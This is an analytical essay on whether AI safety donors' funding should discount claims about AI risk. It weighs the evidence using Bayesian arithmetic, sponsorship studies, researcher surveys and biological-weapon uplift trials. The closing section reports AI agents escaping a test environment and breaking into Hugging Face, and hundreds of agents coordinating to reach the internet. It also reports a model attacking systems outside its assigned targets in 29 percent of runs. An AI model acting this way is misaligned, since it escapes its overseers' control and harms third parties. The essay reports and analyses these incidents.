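A funding tie is a reason to give someone's word less weight, but not to believe the opposite of what they say. It also has no bearing on evidence that a reader can check independently. Much of the argument over AI safety money ignores this. According to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), a White House memo accused effective altruists of preferring to save "shrimp over families". Some of them do fund work on farmed invertebrates, which a voter may find ridiculous, but that has nothing to do with whether an AI system could escape its developers' control.

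### Truth, independence and balance

A funding tie doesn't show whether a claim about AI risk is true, because that depends on AI systems and the people who use them. It is relevant to the speaker's independence, which depends on who pays them and what would happen to that pay if they took a different view. Funding also affects whether public debate is balanced, since that depends on who can afford to be heard.

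A claim can be true even if the campaign promoting it isn't independent and the debate around it is lopsided. For example, a company that makes smoke alarms may pay for a campaign to tell people that smoke alarms save lives. The claim is true, but the campaign isn't independent. If nobody pays for advice on faulty wiring, the debate about fire safety may be lopsided too.

Critics of Moskovitz's giving have good evidence for their concerns about independence in some cases, such as CSET's early reliance on one grantmaker, and about balance, since one organisation makes most of the grants. Some of them write as though they had also shown that the danger from AI is invented. The donors' defenders make a similar mistake when they answer a complaint about balance by insisting that the fellows and researchers are sincere.

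Philosophers use the term *genetic fallacy* for judging a claim by its origin instead of by the evidence for it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Dreams are an unreliable source of chemical theories, but other chemists could test the structure, and it held up.

Dismissing a claim because of who funded it is a fallacy, but funding is relevant when listeners can't test the claim and have only the speaker's word for it, as is often the case. When RAND's Jeff Alstott told senators in 2023 that existing models could help people carry out biological attacks, hardly anyone in the room could have checked. The senators had to decide how far to trust him, so it was fair to ask who funded RAND. If RAND publishes an experiment with its methods and data, its funding matters less because other researchers can repeat the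 work. It still matters a little, because a sponsor can affect which experiments get done and which get published.

### What a speaker's word is worth

Suppose a senator thinks a claim about AI has a 10 percent chance of being true. An expert who is free to affirm or deny it then asserts it. Assume the expert would have a 60 percent chance of asserting it if it were true and a 10 percent chance if it were false.

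Out of 100 claims like this one, 10 would be true, and the expert would assert 6 of them. The expert would also assert 9 of the 90 false ones. Since 6 of those 15 assertions would be correct, the senator should now put the chance that the claim is true at 40 percent. The general rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, is to multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, here 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 6 to 9.

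Now suppose the claim comes from a group that would probably make it whether or not it is true, with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.75 if it is false. Out of 100 claims, 10 of them true, the group would on average assert 9 of the true ones and 67.5 of the false ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so the senator's belief rises only from 10 percent to about 12 percent.

| | Expert free to say either thing | Group that would say it anyway |
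|---|---|---|
| Chance of asserting the claim if true | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Chance of asserting it if false | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| Likelihood ratio | 6 | 1.2 |
| Belief after the assertion, from 10% | 40% | 12% |
| Belief if the speaker considers the claim and declines to assert it | 5% | 4% |

The funding tie therefore makes the assertion much weaker evidence, but belief in the claim is still slightly above the 10 percent where it started. The assertion would push belief below 10 percent only if the group were more likely to make it when it was false. That can happen, as when a manufacturer advertises how safe its product is only when it has had complaints. Anyone who treats a donor's money as evidence against a risk claim has to explain why the group would behave like that manufacturer, and critics of the safety donors rarely do.

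The last row shows that a committed group can be quite informative when it says something its donors wouldn't expect. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, studies the danger of losing control of them. Yet METR's *Why donate?* lists a randomised trial in which experienced software developers systematically overestimated how much AI tools helped them, a result that makes AI look less powerful. One such publication doesn't prove that METR would always report a reassuring finding, but it is a reason to give its alarming findings a ratio well above 1.2.

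Nobody has measured the 0.75, the chance that a group would warn of a danger that isn't real, and most disagreements about funding ties are about that number. Someone who thinks a think tank would warn of catastrophe regardless of the evidence should put it close to 0.9, while someone who thinks its staff would drop the subject if the danger went away should put it much lower. An outsider can estimate it roughly from the group's record, by counting how often it has retracted a warning, lowered a forecast or found that a model couldn't do something.

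### Ten voices or one

If ten experts reach the same view independently, and each one's claim has a likelihood ratio of 2, the ratios multiply to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The odds that the claim is true rise from 1:9 to 1,024:9, and the probability rises from 10 percent to about 99 percent.

If all ten experts are speaking because of one funder's choice, the senator has learned only that the funder found the claim convincing enough to pay for it. If that judgement has a likelihood ratio of 2, the senator's belief rises to 18 percent. Most cases will fall between this one and ten independent judgements. If the experts form three independent groups, and the members of each group got their view from a single source, the combined ratio is 8 and belief reaches 47 percent.

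Even 18 percent may be too high. In a field of 1,000 experts, a donor who wants to publicise ten who are worried can find them whether 600 are worried or only 50. The public learns almost nothing about opinion in the field from hearing those ten, although each is sincere and may have excellent reasons.

A survey is better evidence here because the researchers, not the donor, decide whom to ask. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, an October 2026 essay by Scott Alexander, cites Katja Grace and colleagues' survey of 1,580 people who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics without company ties, and more than half put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at 10 percent or higher. Alexander could have added that Grace works at AI Impacts, to which the FTX Future Fund had promised money for an earlier survey. That tie might have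 affected how she worded the questions, but it can't easily have affected what several hundred academics already believed. However, worried researchers may have been more willing to reply.

### Did the money pick the view or change it?

Grantees may agree with a donor because the donor chose people who already agreed (a selection effect) or because the money led them to agree, or to say they do (an influence effect). Selection skews which experts the public hears from but doesn't change their reasoning, so a reader can still take an argument at face value while ignoring how many people make it. Influence is worse because it may bias the reasoning towards a conclusion.

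The simplest test is to check what people said before they were paid. Alexander dates Dario Amodei's first discussion of superintelligence destroying humanity to 2013, eight years before he co-founded Anthropic. Transformer found a 2019 blog post by another Anthropic co-founder, Ben Mann, titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". Anthropic didn't exist yet, so shares in it can't be where either man got these opinions. Alstott's licensing plan also appears to predate the gift to RAND that arrived in the same month.

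But money can also stop people from changing their minds. Suppose that 200 researchers were all worried about AI in 2020, and a donor funded half of them. By 2026, 30 of the unfunded researchers have stopped worrying, compared with 10 of the funded ones. Every funded researcher who is still worried was worried before the grant, so comparing the dates of their views and their grants shows no influence. Yet the money, or the jobs and friendships that came with it, has kept about 20 people from changing their views.

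Rejected applicants would make a better comparison. Grantmakers often rank applications, and those just above the funding cutoff differ little from those just below it. A researcher could survey applicants on both sides of the cutoff about AI risk before the decision and again three years later. If the funded applicants were then more alarmed than the rejected ones, the funding probably influenced their views. If the two groups still held similar views, the agreement among grantees would be mostly due to selection. The researcher would need to trace rejected applicants who had left the field, since leaving out of boredom or disbelief is part of what the study would measure.

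Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have the records for such a study and could let an independent researcher use them in confidence, but neither appears to have published one. On present evidence, selection looks like the larger effect, mainly because there are many dated examples and nobody has produced a convincing case of a grant that reversed someone's opinion. Such a case would be hard to find, though, if people changed their views gradually and in private.

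Some people have risked or given up money to speak out. Alexander points out that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and probably gave up millions. Their sacrifices are strong evidence that they mean what they say, which answers the charge that money influences their views, but much weaker evidence that a catastrophe is likely, because people also make large sacrifices for false beliefs.

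### What happens when companies pay for research

The best evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine, where researchers have compared thousands of studies with different funders. Andreas Lundh and colleagues pooled 75 papers on drug and device research in a 2017 Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. Manufacturer-sponsored studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

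Standard measures of study quality didn't explain the gap. Industry-funded studies were about as good as the others at assigning patients to treatments at random and following them up, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results only 0.83 times as often as those of the other studies.

A later Cochrane review, *Financial conflicts of interests and results, conclusions, and quality of systematic reviews* (2019), looked at articles that sum up many studies. Here too the difference was in the conclusions, where articles with financial conflicts were almost twice as likely as those without to favour the treatment (a ratio of 1.98). There was no clear difference in the results, though that comparison rests on a single study of 124 reviews. It makes sense for readers who can't avoid sponsored work to read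 the tables before the summary.

The Cochrane ratio of 1.27 shows that sponsored studies report favourable results more often, but not how many of those results are false or how much to discount them. Suppose half of all drugs work, and independent studies report success for 60 percent of the drugs that work and 20 percent of those that don't. A success is then three times as likely if the drug works (a likelihood ratio of 3), and 40 percent of all studies are favourable. Sponsored studies would be favourable 1.27 times as often, or about 51 percent of the time. If all the extra successes came from drugs that don't work, the success rate for those drugs would rise to about 42 percent and the likelihood ratio would fall to 1.4. If success became 1.27 times as likely for both kinds of drug, the likelihood ratio would still be 3.

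The effect can be much larger when the sponsor's whole business depends on the answer. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking wasn't harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. Since it is harmful, readers could learn almost nothing from an industry-linked author's denial.

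There is less evidence about think tanks' donors, and the closest large study covers US nonprofits in general. Marianne Bertrand and four other economists compared the comments that companies and nonprofits sent to federal regulators between 2003 and 2016. Soon after a company's foundation gave to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and its comments were more similar to the company's than other nonprofits' comments were. The timing suggests that the gift had an effect, although a company might also choose to give to a group that was about to comment anyway. The donors in the study all had commercial interests in the rules.

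Some of this applies even to a donor with nothing to sell. In Medical Xpress (2017), Bero, who also worked on the Cochrane review, and her colleagues listed the ways a sponsor can affect a study: the framing of the question, the design, the conduct, the analysis, selective reporting, and "spin" in the conclusions. Drug companies often hold the data and take part in the analysis, but a foundation that gives general support usually does neither. It does affect the framing, since a donor worried about loss of control will fund research on it. Selective reporting and spin can also happen without instructions from the donor, because a grantee who hopes for renewal can put the frightening number in the summary and the reassuring one in an appendix.

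Lundh and colleagues can't show whether foundation funding biases research, because they group foundation-funded studies with all other studies that industry didn't fund. A charity that has spent twenty years looking for a cure also hopes for a particular trial result. Medical researchers have therefore measured industry bias against a baseline that may itself be biased.

Funding from AI safety donors may have a smaller effect than funding from drug companies. Moskovitz doesn't lose a product if a study finds little danger, and most people would be relieved to hear it. But donors also have reputations to protect, and some have held shares in AI companies. Mistaken claims about a drug can be corrected when it fails in ordinary use, but mistaken claims about AI risk may never be corrected this way. If no catastrophe happens, believers can say that precautions worked or that the danger is still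 ahead. The difference between a donor and a seller is also shrinking. The technology news site TNW argued that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on AI companies' valuations, as employees and founders give away their shares.

### The Stanford Review's map

In 2026 two conservative organisations published maps of the network behind AI safety. The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, wrote about what followed after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. It listed a bill that Representative Ted Lieu put forward two days after the companies disclosed the attack, an open letter from AI company staff on 28 July, a technical report by METR and Redwood Research in August, Coxon's resignation, and Amodei's September essay calling for a slower pace. It concluded that effective altruists had planned a campaign for a government-mandated slowdown and used the attack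 to promote it.

To a casual reader, a letter, a report, a resignation and an essay look like separate people reaching the same view. If they all came from a few dozen friends with the same donors, they should count as far fewer than four independent opinions, by the arithmetic above. But the attack was an event, and OpenAI disclosed it despite a commercial interest in keeping quiet, so its admission is stronger evidence than any think tank's opinion.

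Several links fail when checked. The Stanford Review described the letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, as a call on the government to slow development. But Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the letter asked for help building the tools to slow AI "if it ever becomes necessary". Someone who thinks a slowdown today would be a mistake could have signed it.

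The newspaper also claimed that Jaan Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute. It lists the institute and Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund as supporters of Encode AI, one of two nonprofits that helped with the letter. If Tallinn led both, Encode's two donors would effectively be one. But the institute's *Our people* lists Anthony Aguirre as president and chief executive and Max Tegmark as chair. Tallinn is a co-founder and one of five directors. The institute's *Finances* states that Vitalik Buterin, its largest donor, has no part in its decisions.

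The institute would probably claim to be independent even if it weren't, so its statement about Buterin is weak evidence. Its published statement that it refuses money from AI companies, including Anthropic, is better evidence, because one leaked donation would disprove it.

The other nonprofit behind the letter was Guidelight AI Standards. The Stanford Review connected one of its leaders, Steven Adler, to effective altruism through the Roots of Progress Institute, whose founder, Jason Crawford, it called a fellow effective altruist. Crawford is best known for progress studies, a separate movement with a more hopeful view of technology. He represents it in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!* (Collier and Crawford), a published debate about how the two movements differ. The Review also noted that Adler gave to a political committee funded largely by Public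 First, whose main donor it said was Anthropic. Anthropic had barred the use of its gift in federal elections, so the connection shows at most that Adler and Anthropic's staff like some of the same candidates.

Page Hedley, Guidelight's other leader, worked at Longview Philanthropy in 2024 and 2025. The newspaper reported that Longview received $17.9 million in grants from the FTX Future Fund, while a 2022 press report put the figure at $15 million. FTX had failed before Hedley arrived. He also advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which the article described as majority-funded by Coefficient. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* records $10.08 million over three years from February 2025, and Open Philanthropy lists another $1.07 million for a panel of AI experts who make forecasts. These grants are certainly large, but whether they make up a majority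 of the institute's funding depends on its total income. If they do, its forecasts deserve the same extra care as those of any group with one main donor, but the letter's signatories had no need to know about the forecasts. The article leaves out a simpler reason why AI company employees might listen to Hedley and Adler, which is that both used to work at OpenAI.

METR is the most important name on the map because people cite its report as independent evidence. The newspaper's material on METR was mostly biographical. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2014, and Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the report, used to work at Coefficient. The old forum account is evidence that funders selected someone who already had these interests, since Barnes had them long before METR existed to receive a grant. Cotra's old job is more relevant because she helped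 decide where the field's money went.

METR names more than a dozen supporters, including Longview, Astralis and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but also the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Britain's AI Security Institute. Coefficient isn't named, although the list ends with "many others". METR says it has never taken money from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free access to their models.

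That access is a conflict of interest that the article missed. Barnes once wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and mentioned its willingness to take donations from AI company employees. METR has since stopped accepting donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but it still needs those companies to give it access, which is a reason to be gentle with them. Its worried donors give it a reason to be harsher. A reader who wants to correct for these pressures has to decide which is stronger before adjusting METR's estimates of danger up or down.

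The claim of premeditation rests mainly on speed. A Wall Street Journal interview with Coxon appeared 18 minutes before his announcement, and an Encode lawyer reposted the announcement within 15 minutes. Both are consistent with an ordinary embargo, in which a source gives a newspaper the story early on condition that it waits to publish. The timing shows that the publicity was planned, but planned publicity is not evidence that a risk claim is false. Lieu's quick bill also has an ordinary explanation, because he was already worried about AI. He wrote in The New York Times in January 2023 that AI "freaks me out", before the Anthropic-linked contributions of 2025 and 2026 that the article counted against him. To show premeditation, the newspaper would need drafts or messages from before the attack.

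The article ends by conceding that the recommendations "could very well serve to mitigate existential risk", and asks whether that is the network's real motive. The links it reports, even if all correct, would not show that the danger is unreal.

### The $43 billion in Bull Moose's report

The second map, Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine*, adds the $5.9 billion that effective altruist donors and people around Anthropic have spent to the $37.8 billion that they have pledged. Almost seven-eighths of the headline figure is therefore money they have not yet given.

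Bull Moose attributes $3.9 billion in grants to Coefficient, whose published AI grants through 2025 total about $0.9 billion, less than a quarter of that. Much of the rest has nothing to do with AI. Buzzetti, in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, went further and described roughly $6 billion as spent "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes", although a good part of it paid for malaria prevention.

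Accounts of the report's political giving figures differ. The report's summary says that 99.8 percent of $611 million in political giving went to Democrats. In the press release, Buzzetti applies the 99.8 percent only to donations from Anthropic's founders, board and employees, a much smaller group. The New York Post, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, counted safety organisations among the recipients of the $611 million. At most one of these descriptions is likely to be the intended one. The total also includes donations from Reid Hoffman and Reed Hastings, who have given to Democrats for years for reasons largely unrelated to AI.

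If the strongest version of the criticism were correct, it would show that the donors are overwhelmingly Democrats, which Republicans in Congress might reasonably want to know before accepting a donor-funded fellow. That would be relevant to balance and perhaps to independence, but not to whether a risk claim is true, because a model's ability to help someone build a weapon doesn't depend on how its critics vote.

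### The same test for the sceptics

Pixel Envy, a technology blog, found that Bull Moose itself shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which is overseen by President Trump's former chief of staff and received $1 million from Trump. The Stanford Review has ties of its own. Peter Thiel co-founded the newspaper as a student, and Joe Lonsdale, a former editor, co-founded Palantir with him and has given to Leading the Future. These ties don't make either organization's map wrong. The errors were found by comparing the maps with other documents, and they would be errors even if neither organization had donors.

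The New York Post's story on the Bull Moose report quoted Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, as saying that "AI doomerism" would make America fall behind in the global AI race. The Post didn't mention that his group belongs to Leading the Future's network. Suppose that, given this tie, Leamer would make the claim with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.9 if it were false. A reader who gave the claim an even chance of being true should then move from 50 percent to about 51 after learning that he made it. The claim may be true, but his making it is very weak evidence, and readers needed to know about the tie to see that.

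Industry can also make one funder's message seem to come from many independent people. Build American AI launched a $10 million campaign for a single national AI policy. Wired, as quoted by Pixel Envy, reported that a marketing agency offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat. The Future of Life Institute also pays for content. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that it has funded 30 projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month, enough for about twenty videos at that price. Viewers should count videos from the same funder as one source, which they can do only if the creators disclose the funding.

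David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, has made the broadest claim about money on the safety side. In Fortune (2025), he attributes public distrust of AI to a $1 billion effort by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires. If donors created the distrust, it should be highest among people who have seen their campaigns and low in countries where they spend nothing. If people distrust AI because they fear for their jobs, it should be highest among those whose jobs are most at risk. Sacks's evidence is the size of the spending, which shows that someone tried to persuade the public but not whether they succeeded. Even if they did, the public's distrust could still be justified.

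Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio but, unlike them, isn't worried about extinction from AI. Astral Codex Ten points out that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company, while the other two have no such affiliation. That is a fair reason to give LeCun's reassurance less weight, but Bengio has a funding tie too. His nonprofit, LawZero, started in 2025 with money from donors including Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. Those grants can't have caused his change of mind about the risk, because he announced it two years earlier. LeCun spent more than a decade at Meta and kept his view after he left, which is evidence that his salary there doesn't explain it, though his own company now gives him a new financial reason to hold it.

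LeCun argues that language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence, and other researchers can test that claim by building systems and measuring what they do. His stake in the company doesn't make their measurements less reliable.

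## How do the risk claims fare when checked without regard to who paid for them?

Only some of the warnings about AI hold up well when judged without regard to who paid for them. Many researchers with no ties to the donors think a catastrophe is possible, and in 2026 AI systems escaped a test environment and broke into another company's computers. Controlled experiments on biological weapons have been less alarming so far, though they are small and their results go out of date quickly. The likelihood of extinction is still a matter of opinion.

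### Who signed the 2023 statement?

The Center for AI Safety, which released the one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI in May 2023, was an interested party because Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund had both funded it. Hundreds of business leaders and academics signed the statement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023). The center says in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that it confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

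Of the first fifty people listed on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, 21 have listed jobs at technology companies. Seven of them worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, which both had links to the donors. Some of the others have ties too. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Open Philanthropy helped start Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley, and Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit later received money from Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. Even the climate scientist Alan Robock has a tie, because Open Philanthropy, which is interested in every kind of catastrophe, had paid for his group's modelling of nuclear winter.

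Even excluding all these people, some signatories have no obvious tie to the donors and no AI product to sell, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google; Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning; and Laurence Tribe, a constitutional lawyer. The Los Angeles Times asked in its headline whether the statement was a marketing ploy. That is a fair question about the chief executives, since calling their product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, but marketing doesn't explain why Barto signed.

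The statement is still weak evidence about how big the danger is. It gives no probability, so someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand could honestly sign it. It also lists only people who agreed, and nobody counted those who read it and declined.

### What do AI researchers say when someone asks all of them?

Katja Grace's project, AI Impacts, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds have paid part of its costs, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, so its funding is open to the same suspicion as the center's.

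The donors had no say in who answered, though. For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) invited everyone they could reach who had published in the previous year at six leading AI conferences and journals. Of about 20,000 people invited, 2,778 took part. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents were paid, typically $50, to encourage people without strong opinions to answer.

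One question, unchanged over the last three surveys, is how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Survey taken in | Researchers in the survey | Mean answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 15.7% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 16.2% | 5% |
| 2024 (published September 2026) | 1,580 | 18.3% | 10% |

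The newest figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The doubling of the median from 5 to 10 overstates the change in opinion, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a modest shift can move the median that far. The mean rose by only about two points. The answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them, so they predate the alarms of summer 2026.

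About 90 percent of the people invited in 2024 didn't reply, so worried researchers may have been more likely to take part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace describes several checks on the 2023 survey. Only about 10 percent of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" gave the same median as everyone else, 5 percent. About 95 percent of people who answered one question finished the survey, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction.

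These are good answers to the charge that activists filled in the survey, but the respondents least likely to have an agenda are also those who have thought least about the question. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part and told Scientific American that most respondents probably weren't doing a careful risk analysis.

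The answers support him. In 2023 one random group of respondents gave a median estimate of 5 percent for the chance that AI would cause extinction or disempowerment in any way. Another random group gave a median of 10 percent for the chance that this would happen because humans couldn't control advanced AI. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because it is one of the ways the first could happen. The 2022 answers had the same inconsistency. Grace and colleagues acknowledge how much wording matters, and cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked.

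Dietterich also objected that some questions told people to assume machines would one day outperform humans at every task. This objection is weaker because the three questions about extinction don't include that assumption. On the question about long-term effects, which does include it, 38 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance, compared with 41 to 51 percent for the extinction questions.

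Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out that the survey leaves out the main conferences on AI ethics. Researchers who publish there might well rank the dangers differently, although even those AI Impacts did survey worry more about other things than about powerful AI with badly set goals. In the 2024 survey, 46 percent thought that risk deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 83 percent for the spread of false information. Thirty-four percent preferred faster AI progress, and 34 percent preferred slower.

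Surveys by others have had varied results. Portfolio cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. This is compatible with AI Impacts' figures, because someone can think extinction has a 10 percent chance and still worry more about problems that already exist. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* mentions a separate survey that found a median of 2 percent on a similar question.

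In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 published AI researchers about systems that can improve themselves. About 64 percent found it at least somewhat plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Nearly half also expected AI's long-term effect to be good. Cybernews has no obvious link to the safety donors, so the result is a useful cross-check. With 103 respondents, though, the percentages could easily be off by nine points.

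Survey estimates of extinction risk from AI can depend more on who is asked than on who pays. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that put a version of AI Impacts' question to people arriving at a Harvard talk on the subject. Their mean answer was 50.5 percent, three times that of the AI researchers AI Impacts surveyed, mostly because people who worry about extinction are more likely to attend such a talk.

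Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical than company researchers that AI progress would become explosive. Portfolio notes that AI Impacts probably hears from too few people at the leading companies, which now publish less. If so, a survey that included more of them might find more worry about AI. Company staff know the newest systems best, but they also have the most to gain if people believe those systems will soon be very powerful. Krueger also has an interest, because he heads a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI.

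The surveys show that the concern isn't confined to people the donors pay, though they can't establish whether the risk is 2 percent or 20 percent. In the 2024 survey, roughly 760 published researchers gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10 percent chance, and that count doesn't depend on the views of people who didn't reply.

### Do funded organisations publish results their donors wouldn't like?

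RAND's *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* came out in October 2023, within a year of RAND's first large gifts from Open Philanthropy. In this preliminary study, which the House Science Committee leaders' letter cited in a footnote, experts posing as attackers questioned language models about fictional biological plots.

Mouton, Lucas and Guest published the full study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, in January 2024. They gave teams of experts a scenario and asked them to plan an attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. There were 12 main teams and three more with different backgrounds, according to a forum summary, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*. Other experts then scored the plans for biological and operational feasibility. The average scores of the two groups were "statistically indistinguishable",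 and none of the plans was viable.

The result was awkward for RAND after what Jeff Alstott had told senators four months earlier. It was also unhelpful to Open Philanthropy, which had just paid RAND for biosecurity work. Open Philanthropy kept funding RAND, although a donor who wanted only frightening results would have had good reason to stop.

The RAND study is not very reassuring, because with about 15 teams it could have detected only a large difference, and nobody tried to carry out a plan. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought RAND and OpenAI might both have overstated their conclusions. In OpenAI's experiment, people worked alone to find information that an attacker would need, and OpenAI concluded that its GPT-4 model gave "at most a mild uplift". Critics of the OpenAI study objected to a statistical correction that changed which results counted as significant.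 OpenAI sells the model, so it had a much more obvious interest in a mild result than RAND did.

RAND's later publications reached mixed conclusions. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued that models could already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. They relied on examples of what models can do, without a comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much a user would gain over searching the internet. But they looked at newer models than RAND's earlier publication did, so both could be right about the models they examined. According to CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), another RAND report from 2025 concluded that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons because of safeguards in command systems, but that this could change if countries built AI into those systems.

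The Forecasting Research Institute has also published results that don't suit its main known donor, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In June 2026 it reported that its expert panel's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. The panel's median estimate of the chance of that was 80 percent. AGI here means roughly AI that outperforms skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Coefficient is spending as though governments have far less time. The 2050 date weakens the case for acting quickly, but it doesn't show that AGI would be safe.

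The institute has also corrected a mistake in its reporting. It had asked its panel of experts to predict what share of panellists would later describe AI progress by 2030 as "rapid", and the average prediction was 23 percent. It first misreported this as experts giving rapid progress a 23 percent chance. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute rewrote the passage after an outside critic objected.

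These examples show that some unwelcome results get published, but not how many go unpublished. One safeguard is for researchers to register their plans before they start, so they can't quietly change the question or drop a disappointing result.

### What happened when novices used AI in a laboratory?

The best experiment on AI and biology so far registered its plan in advance. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked without instruction on five tasks that imitate stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know who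 had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69 percent succeeded, against 55 percent) and tended to get further through the steps of each task. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but plausible values ranged from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

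Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from about 7 percent to about 12 percent, a trial of this size would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it. They also supplied the equipment and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so the results provide little evidence about whether a novice could set up a laboratory and do the whole job alone.

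In a companion study, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12 percent of participants would succeed without AI and 27 percent with it. They overestimated how well novices would do in general and, as far as the trial can show, how much AI would help them. If knowledgeable people can misjudge an eight-week experiment this badly, their survey estimates of the risk of human extinction should also have wide error bars.

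The trial's two named funders have different interests. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, which would prefer to find that their models give little help. Sentinel Bio funds work on biosecurity, which looks more urgent if the models give a lot. Each funder had a representative on the advisory board and was consulted on parts of the design, but neither had authority over it. One of the senior researchers worked at METR. Some findings suit the Forum's members and others suit Sentinel Bio, which is reassuring about how Hong and colleagues reported them.

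The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and nobody appears to have repeated it with 2026 models. Developers publish safety reports, called system cards, on their new models, but these rely largely on the company's own judgement. In June 2026 Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. These findings are compatible with the trial's result, because a well-funded group with trained scientists can use advice that a beginner can't follow. For the same reason, the trial is a poor guide to the risk from the most dangerous users.

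### Did the critics of 2023 turn out to be wrong?

Critics of the 2023 survey thought fears of AI escaping human control were guesswork. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He told Scientific American that it emphasised "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen.

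The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 happened during an OpenAI test, without the researchers' knowledge. According to Insider.gr's Greek reprint of a Bloomberg article, other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, and METR and OpenAI later described how hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. In September the UK's AI Security Institute reported on simulations of OpenAI's next model, Astra, with some safeguards switched off. Astra attacked computer systems outside its assigned targets in 29 percent of runs without being asked to, compared with 6 percent for an earlier OpenAI model.

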